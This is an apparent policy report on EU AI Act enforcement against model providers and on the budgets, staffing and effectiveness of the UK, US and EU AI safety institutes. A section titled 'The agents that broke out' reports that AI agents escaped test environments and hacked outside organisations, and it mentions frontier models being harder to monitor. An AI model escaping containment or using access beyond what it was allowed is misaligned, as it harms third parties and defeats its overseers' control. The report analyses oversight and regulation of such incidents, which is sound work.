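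Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents national governments. The office can do this to judge compliance when the company's information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. It may demand access through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to reach a model, or other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint outside experts to run the evaluation.

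Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to comply with its duties. It can also order the company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. Its strongest power is to make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, reports that its model is of no use to hackers. Officials ask for the records of its tests, and Alder sends a two-page summary. They decide this is not enough, consult the AI Board, and demand access to the model with its safeguards off. Contractors then find that the model can break into a well-defended network. The Commission could order Alder to add a filter and, if the filter failed, to stop offering the model in Europe. Withdrawing the model would work if customers reached it through Alder's servers, but would achieve much less if Alder had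 released the weights.

Alder might settle the matter earlier. The office can open a "structured dialogue" with a company about its tests and safeguards before demanding access or ordering measures. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often change their behaviour to end an investigation. He warns that accepting vague promises would show companies that the office wants to avoid confrontation. A binding promise could still protect people sooner than a fine, which a company might fight in court for years.

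### What a fine could cost

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. If Alder had a turnover of €200 million, its maximum fine would be €15 million, or 7.5 percent of its turnover. If its turnover were €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

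The maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind when a company grows quickly. If Alder's turnover rose from €1 billion one year to €4 billion the next, its maximum fine in the second year would be €30 million, less than 1 percent of that year's turnover.

Article 101 applies the 3 percent maximum fine to companies that ignore a request for information or deny access for an evaluation, as well as to misleading answers and breaches of the main duties. Christoph gives a lower maximum for the two refusals, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures come from Article 99, which deals with misleading answers to national authorities and to the private bodies that certify products. If the maximum for refusing were lower, a company with something to hide might save money by not cooperating.

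The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must first share its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to respond. It also has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests for information

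The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. He describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

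Most of them seem to have received questions about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. According to Euractiv, there were more than 30 such developers.

Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Virkkunen would not name them, but explained that the office had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them in recent months. She described questions on these subjects:

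- how companies protect their models, including the buildings and equipment that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The question about evaluators follows up on the most contentious part of the Code. By comparing several companies' answers, officials could see which ones give their evaluators unusually little to work with.

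Euractiv does not report how many questions the letters contained or the deadline, which Article 91 requires the Commission to set. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler thought they were less simple than that suggests. In EU competition cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which a company that ignores the first letter gets a second and risks a fine if it ignores that too. But the wording of Article 101 seems to allow a fine sooner. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing a request is "finable on its own".

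In May, Christoph had suggested asking every signatory of the Code to show how it was keeping its commitments, which would have given officials a baseline for later comparisons. The office chose a narrower approach, which was probably a sensible use of a small staff. But a company that had been friendly and talkative in the spring may have avoided formal questions that it should have had to answer in writing.

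### The agents that broke out

The requests followed two incidents that became public that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began, Commission officials told Reuters they were in talks with both companies (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

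It's hard to know how far the incidents shaped the August letters. The office would probably have used its new powers that month anyway, and the copyright questions had nothing to do with hacking. But on 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the security questions covered, as well as theft, whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

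In the autumn, the office sent more specific requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. The German news agency dpa-AFX published *KI-Angriffe* (2026) on the day of the panel's special meeting, and panel members contributed their own questions after the meeting. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the office sent these questions in one round or two.

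Asking about *every* case is useful because the public knows about only the incidents that the companies disclosed, which were bad enough that outsiders had noticed them or soon would have. A full answer would also include any small escapes that harmed nobody, so officials could estimate how often a company's containment fails. The company has a strong reason to answer truthfully, because a false answer could cost it more than the escapes themselves.

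The office has already shared some of what it knows with other policymakers. In November its staff briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum of companies and civil society groups on recent developments, including incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Board heard a similar briefing two days later. A national minister deciding whether to connect AI agents to a tax system could use such information long before any investigation ends.

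### Does the law reach a model before its release?

Both incidents happened while the companies were testing their models. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the cases as the first test of the Act's limits. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the exclusion puts the incidents outside the office's jurisdiction.

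The exclusion is meant to let researchers try things that might fail, without universities having to write a report for the EU before every experiment. Lawmakers also had little reason to expect a failed experiment to break into another company's computers.

The case for applying the Act starts with Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. According to Stanciuc, sources made a similar argument to Bloomberg, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If Article 2(8) excluded everything before release, the word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect.

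Defenders of the companies can reply that Article 55 applies only to providers of models on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers of the models they sell, but that doesn't automatically bring a model they are still training under the Act. The answer may therefore depend on whether and when the company released the model that escaped. If the company had released it before the escape, the exclusion for testing before release no longer covers it. If the company released it afterward, the office could ask whether the risk assessment that came with the release dealt properly with the escape. The hardest case for the office would be a model the company never released.

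Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion does not cover. This exception could be read to cover an agent that attacks a real company, since the attack happens in the real world. That argument looks weaker than the one from Article 55, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for its agent to get out.

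The Act's preamble adds another limit. A company's duties don't apply when it uses its own model purely for internal work that is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. A company that used its best model only to help build the next one might argue that it meets these conditions. Yet the Scientific Panel discussed this as one of several situations in October, because much of the risk from recursive self-improvement would arise before anyone outside the company could use the model. The company would find it much harder to argue that it meets the conditions if an agent got into personal data on someone else's servers.

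Virkkunen gave the Commission's public answer on 9 October, saying that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). By sending the requests, the Commission also acted as though the Act applied. Neither the statement nor the requests settle the dispute. Officials can ask questions to find out whether a duty applies, but to fine one of the companies, they would need a detailed legal argument that could survive in court.

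The Commission seems to have the stronger argument for any model that a company has released or later releases. If judges disagreed, the office could still require careful tests of finished models, but it would have no authority over how safely companies ran those tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The office is also looking for ways to see more of what happens before AI models are released. On 27 November it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes this as giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

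An ordinary outside tester gets a few weeks of access to a nearly finished model. An evaluator embedded in the company might notice early that its test machines are connected to the internet, and warn someone before an agent finds the connection. The office suggests that embedded evaluators might use models otherwise limited to staff, read incident records, and receive advance notice of new training methods.

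Many of the office's questions are about independence. After a year among a company's staff, evaluators may start to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. The workshop may therefore discuss rotating evaluators and making them wait before they join a company they have assessed. The office also wants views on what evaluators could publish, how long a company could delay publication, and how a report should indicate that the company has removed something. An earlier workshop produced the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which covers evaluators' qualifications and independence. The new call also raises the possibility that a regulator could grade evaluators itself.

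This would help with the complaint that companies choose their own assessors, but the call does not oblige companies to take part. If the research exclusion does cover unreleased models, the office may need the companies' consent for the most valuable part of the access.

### New duties under the AI Omnibus

While the office was preparing to supervise models, EU lawmakers also gave it more AI products to supervise. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, makes the office responsible for AI products whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI products.

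The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the product and the model behind it. This spares OpenAI from dealing with 27 national authorities over one product, and lets officials who already know the model examine the product too. If a Spanish bank builds a chatbot on the same model, a Spanish authority supervises the chatbot, and the office remains responsible for the model.

The AI Office also has more work. Since 2 August, chatbots have had to tell users that they are not human, and deepfakes have had to carry labels. Since 2 December, the law has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. A case involving the chatbot Grok, for example, could reach the office because xAI makes the model and X offers the chatbot to its users. In January the Commission opened an investigation into X under a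 different law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated images of this kind appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Omnibus also gives the office some relief by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. Christoph still expected the extra responsibilities to worsen the office's staff shortage. Managers may find it hard to protect the time of staff who work on containment, because voters are much more likely to notice a scandal over explicit images than a company's poor containment of its test models.

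### What had not happened by December

On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information, for which we are currently assessing the replies", as Stanciuc reported two days later. The Commission had therefore not opened a formal case against either company. It also had not announced an Article 92 evaluation, an order to change or withdraw a model, or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

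Four months is not long by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares the timeline with that of the Digital Services Act, whose main rules for the largest platforms applied from August 2023. The Commission opened its first case, against X, within months, and none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw officials asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. A formal AI case in December or January would roughly match that pace, although the AI Office has fewer people and less experience than the team that enforced the Digital Services Act.

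The American restrictions in June were much faster, but they left Anthropic little chance to dispute the evidence. The European procedure gives a company time to respond and lets it appeal in court, but it did nothing to contain an agent in July. Until the AI Office issues an order, Europeans depend on voluntary fixes by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Politics could slow the office further. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate competition law, according to The Next Web. Both companies facing possible investigations are also American, though there is no public evidence that the threat has affected the AI cases. The signatories of the open letter want the Commission to follow its requests by using all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Ordering an evaluation would be the most informative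 next step because it would give officials their own test results to compare with the companies' answers.

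## Staff, money and ways to judge effectiveness

Five days before the EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff. The US institute is also small. Both are usually compared with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests many of the same companies' models. The UK institute has far more money than the US one, but neither can compel anyone to cooperate.

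### Is the British budget six or eight times the American one?

In November 2026, ABC News put the US institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. A few months earlier, Transformer had written that the British institute had almost six times the US institute's funding. The two reports used different figures for the US institute. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and it also has a $10 million loan, split across two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. Transformer added half of the loan to this year's appropriation and got about $15 million.

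The reports roughly agree about the British budget, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, that is about £60 million to £67 million a year. The $15 million figure is the better guide to what American testers can spend in 2026, and $10 million to what they can count on after the loan runs out.

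The British and US institutes probably differ less in testing than in money. Some of the British budget goes to outside researchers, and the AI Security Institute says its grant funding is more than £15 million. The US institute can consult weapons experts paid by other agencies.

Even so, the gap is likely to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the British institute an additional £120 million ($161 million). If the government spread that over four years, the increase alone would be about $40 million a year, four times the American appropriation. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the US institute's funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, according to Transformer, but a House rule stops a bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, roughly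 the British institute's current budget.

The EU AI Office had €46.5 million (about $55 million), according to Centre for Future Generations figures cited in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (September 2025). That was less than half of the £100 million the British institute started with. But the £100 million was a starting sum, not a yearly budget, and the EU AI Office also has to pay for work on copyright, innovation and consumer products.

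### Counting the staff

Published staff numbers come from different months and don't all count the same people. The 2025 figures below come from Transformer. The later British figure comes from the annual report of DSIT, the science department that housed the institute until 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) gives the figure for September 2026, citing the New York Times.

| Date | Body | Staff |
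|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | UK institute | about 250, including about 90 technical staff |
| September 2025 | EU AI Office | more than 125 |
| Year to March 2026 | UK institute | more than 100 technical staff |
| June 2026 | EU AI Office | 140, about 40 of them working on AI safety |
| July 2026 | EU unit that evaluates models | 36 |
| Summer 2026 | US institute | less than a third of the British total |
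| September 2026 | EU AI safety unit | about 40 |

The US institute had no more than about 80 people in the summer of 2026, assuming the British institute still had about 250. The EU AI Office had planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160, but six months after that deadline it had 140.

The think tank Pour Demain estimated that the EU will need at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units. These targets depend on guesses about how many models there will be and how much testing can be automated.

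The unit would have to add about 31 people a year to grow from 36 to 160 by mid-2030. The whole office grew by at most 15 between September 2025 and June 2026, a rate of about 20 a year. At that rate, the unit would have about 115 people by mid-2030, even if every new recruit joined it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Pour Demain's 160 may include supervisors outside the unit.

AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. The August requests for information only partly fit that prediction, since more than 30 companies received one. But sending the same letter to many companies takes much less work than testing a single model properly.

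### Pay, nationality and departures

EU job postings in 2025 offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year, and 15 salaries of $1 million would use up the US institute's $15 million.

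The British institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates, and for many technical jobs it accepts people of almost any nationality. The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and officials feel informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Hiring takes several months, during which some candidates accept other jobs. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The post was still empty in September 2025, but the office has since filled it.

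The citizenship rule matters more because Europe has few AI experts to choose from. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface called the pool "very small" and pointed out that sought-after experts often move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, said that freedom from much of the usual civil service bureaucracy let it work like a start-up. The institute also had no law to enforce, so it could hire people interested in research but not regulation.

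Experts also move between the institutes. Friederike Grosse-Holz left the British institute for the EU AI Office's safety unit, and at least two of the office's staff went the other way in 2025. These moves keep their knowledge inside government. A departure like Geoffrey Irving's is a greater loss. He left Google DeepMind to join the British institute, but the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) describes him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, another organisation. The US institute lost two directors in 2026, and ABC News reported other departures without giving a number. In the summer, Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety.

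### Four measures of effectiveness

An institute with a large staff could still achieve little. Four kinds of result are worth measuring separately, because an institute can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Definition | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Access obtained | How much of a model testers can examine, and how early | The share of major models tested before release, the number of days allowed, and whether testers could turn the safeguards off |
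| Quality of tests | How well the results match what the model can really do | Other teams get the same results, and few serious flaws of the kind tested for appear after release |
| Changes made to models | What companies fix or restrict because of a finding | Dated records of the report and the fix, and a second test in which the original attack fails |
| Effect on rules or decisions | What officials, lawmakers or standards bodies do differently | A published reason that cites the finding, or drafts from before and after it arrived |

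Access is the easiest measure to check. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the British institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is good evidence, though it would be stronger if it included the number of days of access. Totals are less useful because they count different things. DSIT counts more than 30 advanced models that the British institute has tested, while NIST counts more than 40 evaluations by the US institute. A single model can go through several evaluations, so these figures don't show that the US institute has done more work with its budget, which is a sixth of the British one.

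Institutes could judge the quality of their tests with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, finds 20 flaws in a model. An institute's testers, working separately, find 12, and 8 of these are also on Alder's list. The testers found 8 of Alder's 20, or 40 percent, so their 12 are probably about 40 percent of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 30. Together the two teams found 24, which leaves about 6 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will find the easy flaws. Still, a company and an institute could do this calculation privately and publish only the result.

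When a model fails after release, it is hard to tell whether an institute's testing was at fault. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds told ministers that the British institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Her question doesn't establish why. The testers may not have had access to that version of Grok. They may have had access but missed the problem or never looked for it, which would mean their tests were inadequate. Or they may have found the problem and warned the company, which did nothing.

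The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the British institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic addressed before release. He gave no figure and did not separate serious flaws from trivial ones (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The American fixes of 2025 are better documented because the companies described the flaws the testers had found.

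The British institute seems to have more influence over decisions than the US institute. Transformer says it contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. Computer Weekly reported that the government moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in 2026. On 29 November, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

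The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee as he announced four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript. The public rarely sees a more direct link between research and policy than a leader quoting testers as he announces a policy. But Burnham also credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee that had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, wrote that the prime minister had picked up many of the report's principles. Burnham's four principles are not yet law.

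### Why cause is hard to show

Even good records of access and fixes would not show how much difference an institute had made. Suppose testers report 12 flaws to Alder and it fixes 11. If Alder's engineers had already logged 7 of those 11, the testers contributed at most 4, and fewer if the engineers would have found some of those before release. A minister could still claim that the institute had made the model safer in 11 ways. The engineers' dated log would help show which fixes were due to the testers, but Alder has no obvious reason to share it.

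Companies that take part voluntarily also choose which models to submit. Equally skilled testers could find little and seem unnecessary if companies submit only models they are confident about, or find a lot and seem very effective if companies submit the ones that worry them. Compulsory testing of every major model would remove this problem, which is one argument for legal powers even if they make cooperation less friendly.

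Secrecy makes the first two problems worse because outsiders cannot compare what testers reported with what happened later. Companies may also limit what evaluators publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good security reasons for such redactions, but outsiders cannot judge those reasons without seeing the missing text.

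Prevented harm is also very hard to observe. If testers stop a model from helping someone make a poison, nobody will know who would have used the poison. Researchers could partly address this by comparing similar models that did and did not go through government testing, but there are few frontier models, and the companies that avoid testing differ from the others in many ways.

### What outside reviewers have found

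On 18 November, the UK House of Commons published the most substantial official review of 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The review calls the institute's work "invaluable" but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

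The committee used written submissions and hearings. On 13 October it questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, independent experts, and the institute's director, Henry De Zoete. Hearings are good at bringing out disagreements, and they let the MPs press witnesses who might otherwise have stayed vague. But they can't establish whether a test was sound, and the committee was mainly reviewing British policy, not auditing the institute's results.

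It identified ten gaps in that policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports and stop a release. The EU AI Office has versions of all three powers for the models it supervises. British MPs who admire their own institute want it to have similar legal backing. The EU is still trying to get the staff and early access that Britain already has.

No audit office seems to have published a review of the US institute or the EU AI Office in 2025 or 2026. Academic work on AI safety institutes has mostly described how governments set them up and what they should share, without measuring results. An audit office would be well suited to measuring them, because its staff could read confidential findings and company correspondence and publish a judgement without revealing the details.

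The most pointed comparison still comes from Transformer, which looked at the system cards (the companies' own safety documents) for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable. In them, the companies credit the British institute with several finds and the US institute with none. The cards are a sensible place to check because companies write them for their own purposes and have no particular reason to flatter the British institute.

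The lack of credit to the US institute in a company's card is still weak evidence about its effectiveness. Companies decide what goes in a card, and American testers may have given their findings to the government in classified form or asked a company not to mention them. The two institutes may also have had different jobs. A team that measures how well a model hacks will find fewer holes in the model's safeguards than a team that spends the same weeks attacking them. The reported instruction to stop publishing may also have made everyone more cautious about naming the US institute.

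Staff numbers also matter when comparing test results. Suppose the British testers found six vulnerabilities and the Americans, with a third of the staff, could expect to find two. If discoveries occur at random, the Americans would have about a 14 percent chance (e^−2) of finding none, so finding none would not show whether they were less skilled.

The comparison still provides some evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly credited American testers with finding flaws in 2025, so they were willing to give such credit then. If several more cards from different companies credit only British testers, it will be hard to explain the pattern by secrecy or chance.

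### The clearinghouse proposal

Outside testers who depend on companies for work have another reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations, vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate. A firm that earns half its income from Alder could lose that income if it gives Alder a bad report.

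The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body between AI companies and their auditors that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. Companies that chose to take part would pay fees to fund the audits. The clearinghouse would assign each company an auditor, so companies could not pick a lenient one or threaten to take their business elsewhere. The proposal is partly modeled on the auditing of public companies' accounts, where an independent board accredits auditors under government oversight, although those companies normally choose their own auditor.

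The costs would include the accreditation staff, the audits and the time company engineers spend supporting them. If the clearinghouse ordered 30 audits a year at $500,000 each, the audits alone would cost $15 million, as much as the US institute's 2026 budget, not counting the cost of the clearinghouse. Frontier developers could easily afford this, but a small developer might struggle, so the fees would probably have to rise with company size.

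The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, and if a few large companies provide most of the money, they can pressure the clearinghouse by threatening to leave. That would still be better than the present arrangement, in which a company can put the same pressure on a single small firm. A compulsory fee would solve the problem, but Congress would have to pass it.

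The federation prefers private auditors partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The White House's treatment of the US institute in 2026 makes that worry understandable. A president could also pressure a clearinghouse, but pressuring a dozen separate auditing firms would be harder.

There are also good reasons to keep some testing inside government. Officials can combine a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, and can warn a ministry or a power company the same day. Private auditors would need security clearances for this work, and each additional firm with access to an unprotected model is another place it could be stolen from. Private auditors would also compete with the institutes for the same few experts, and could probably pay them more.

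The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes an alternative that would address the pay problem. The Commerce Department would set up a federally funded research centre, a type of laboratory that an outside organisation runs for the government. The centre could recruit from the same pool of people as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. It would depend on public money instead of company fees, so Congress could still underfund it.

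Dividing the work seems more promising than using one approach for everything. Accredited auditors could check ordinary safeguards and company procedures, which takes many people but little secret information, while government testers concentrated on weapons, serious hacking and loss of control. The US institute's 80 or so staff could then spend their time on tests that nobody else can run.
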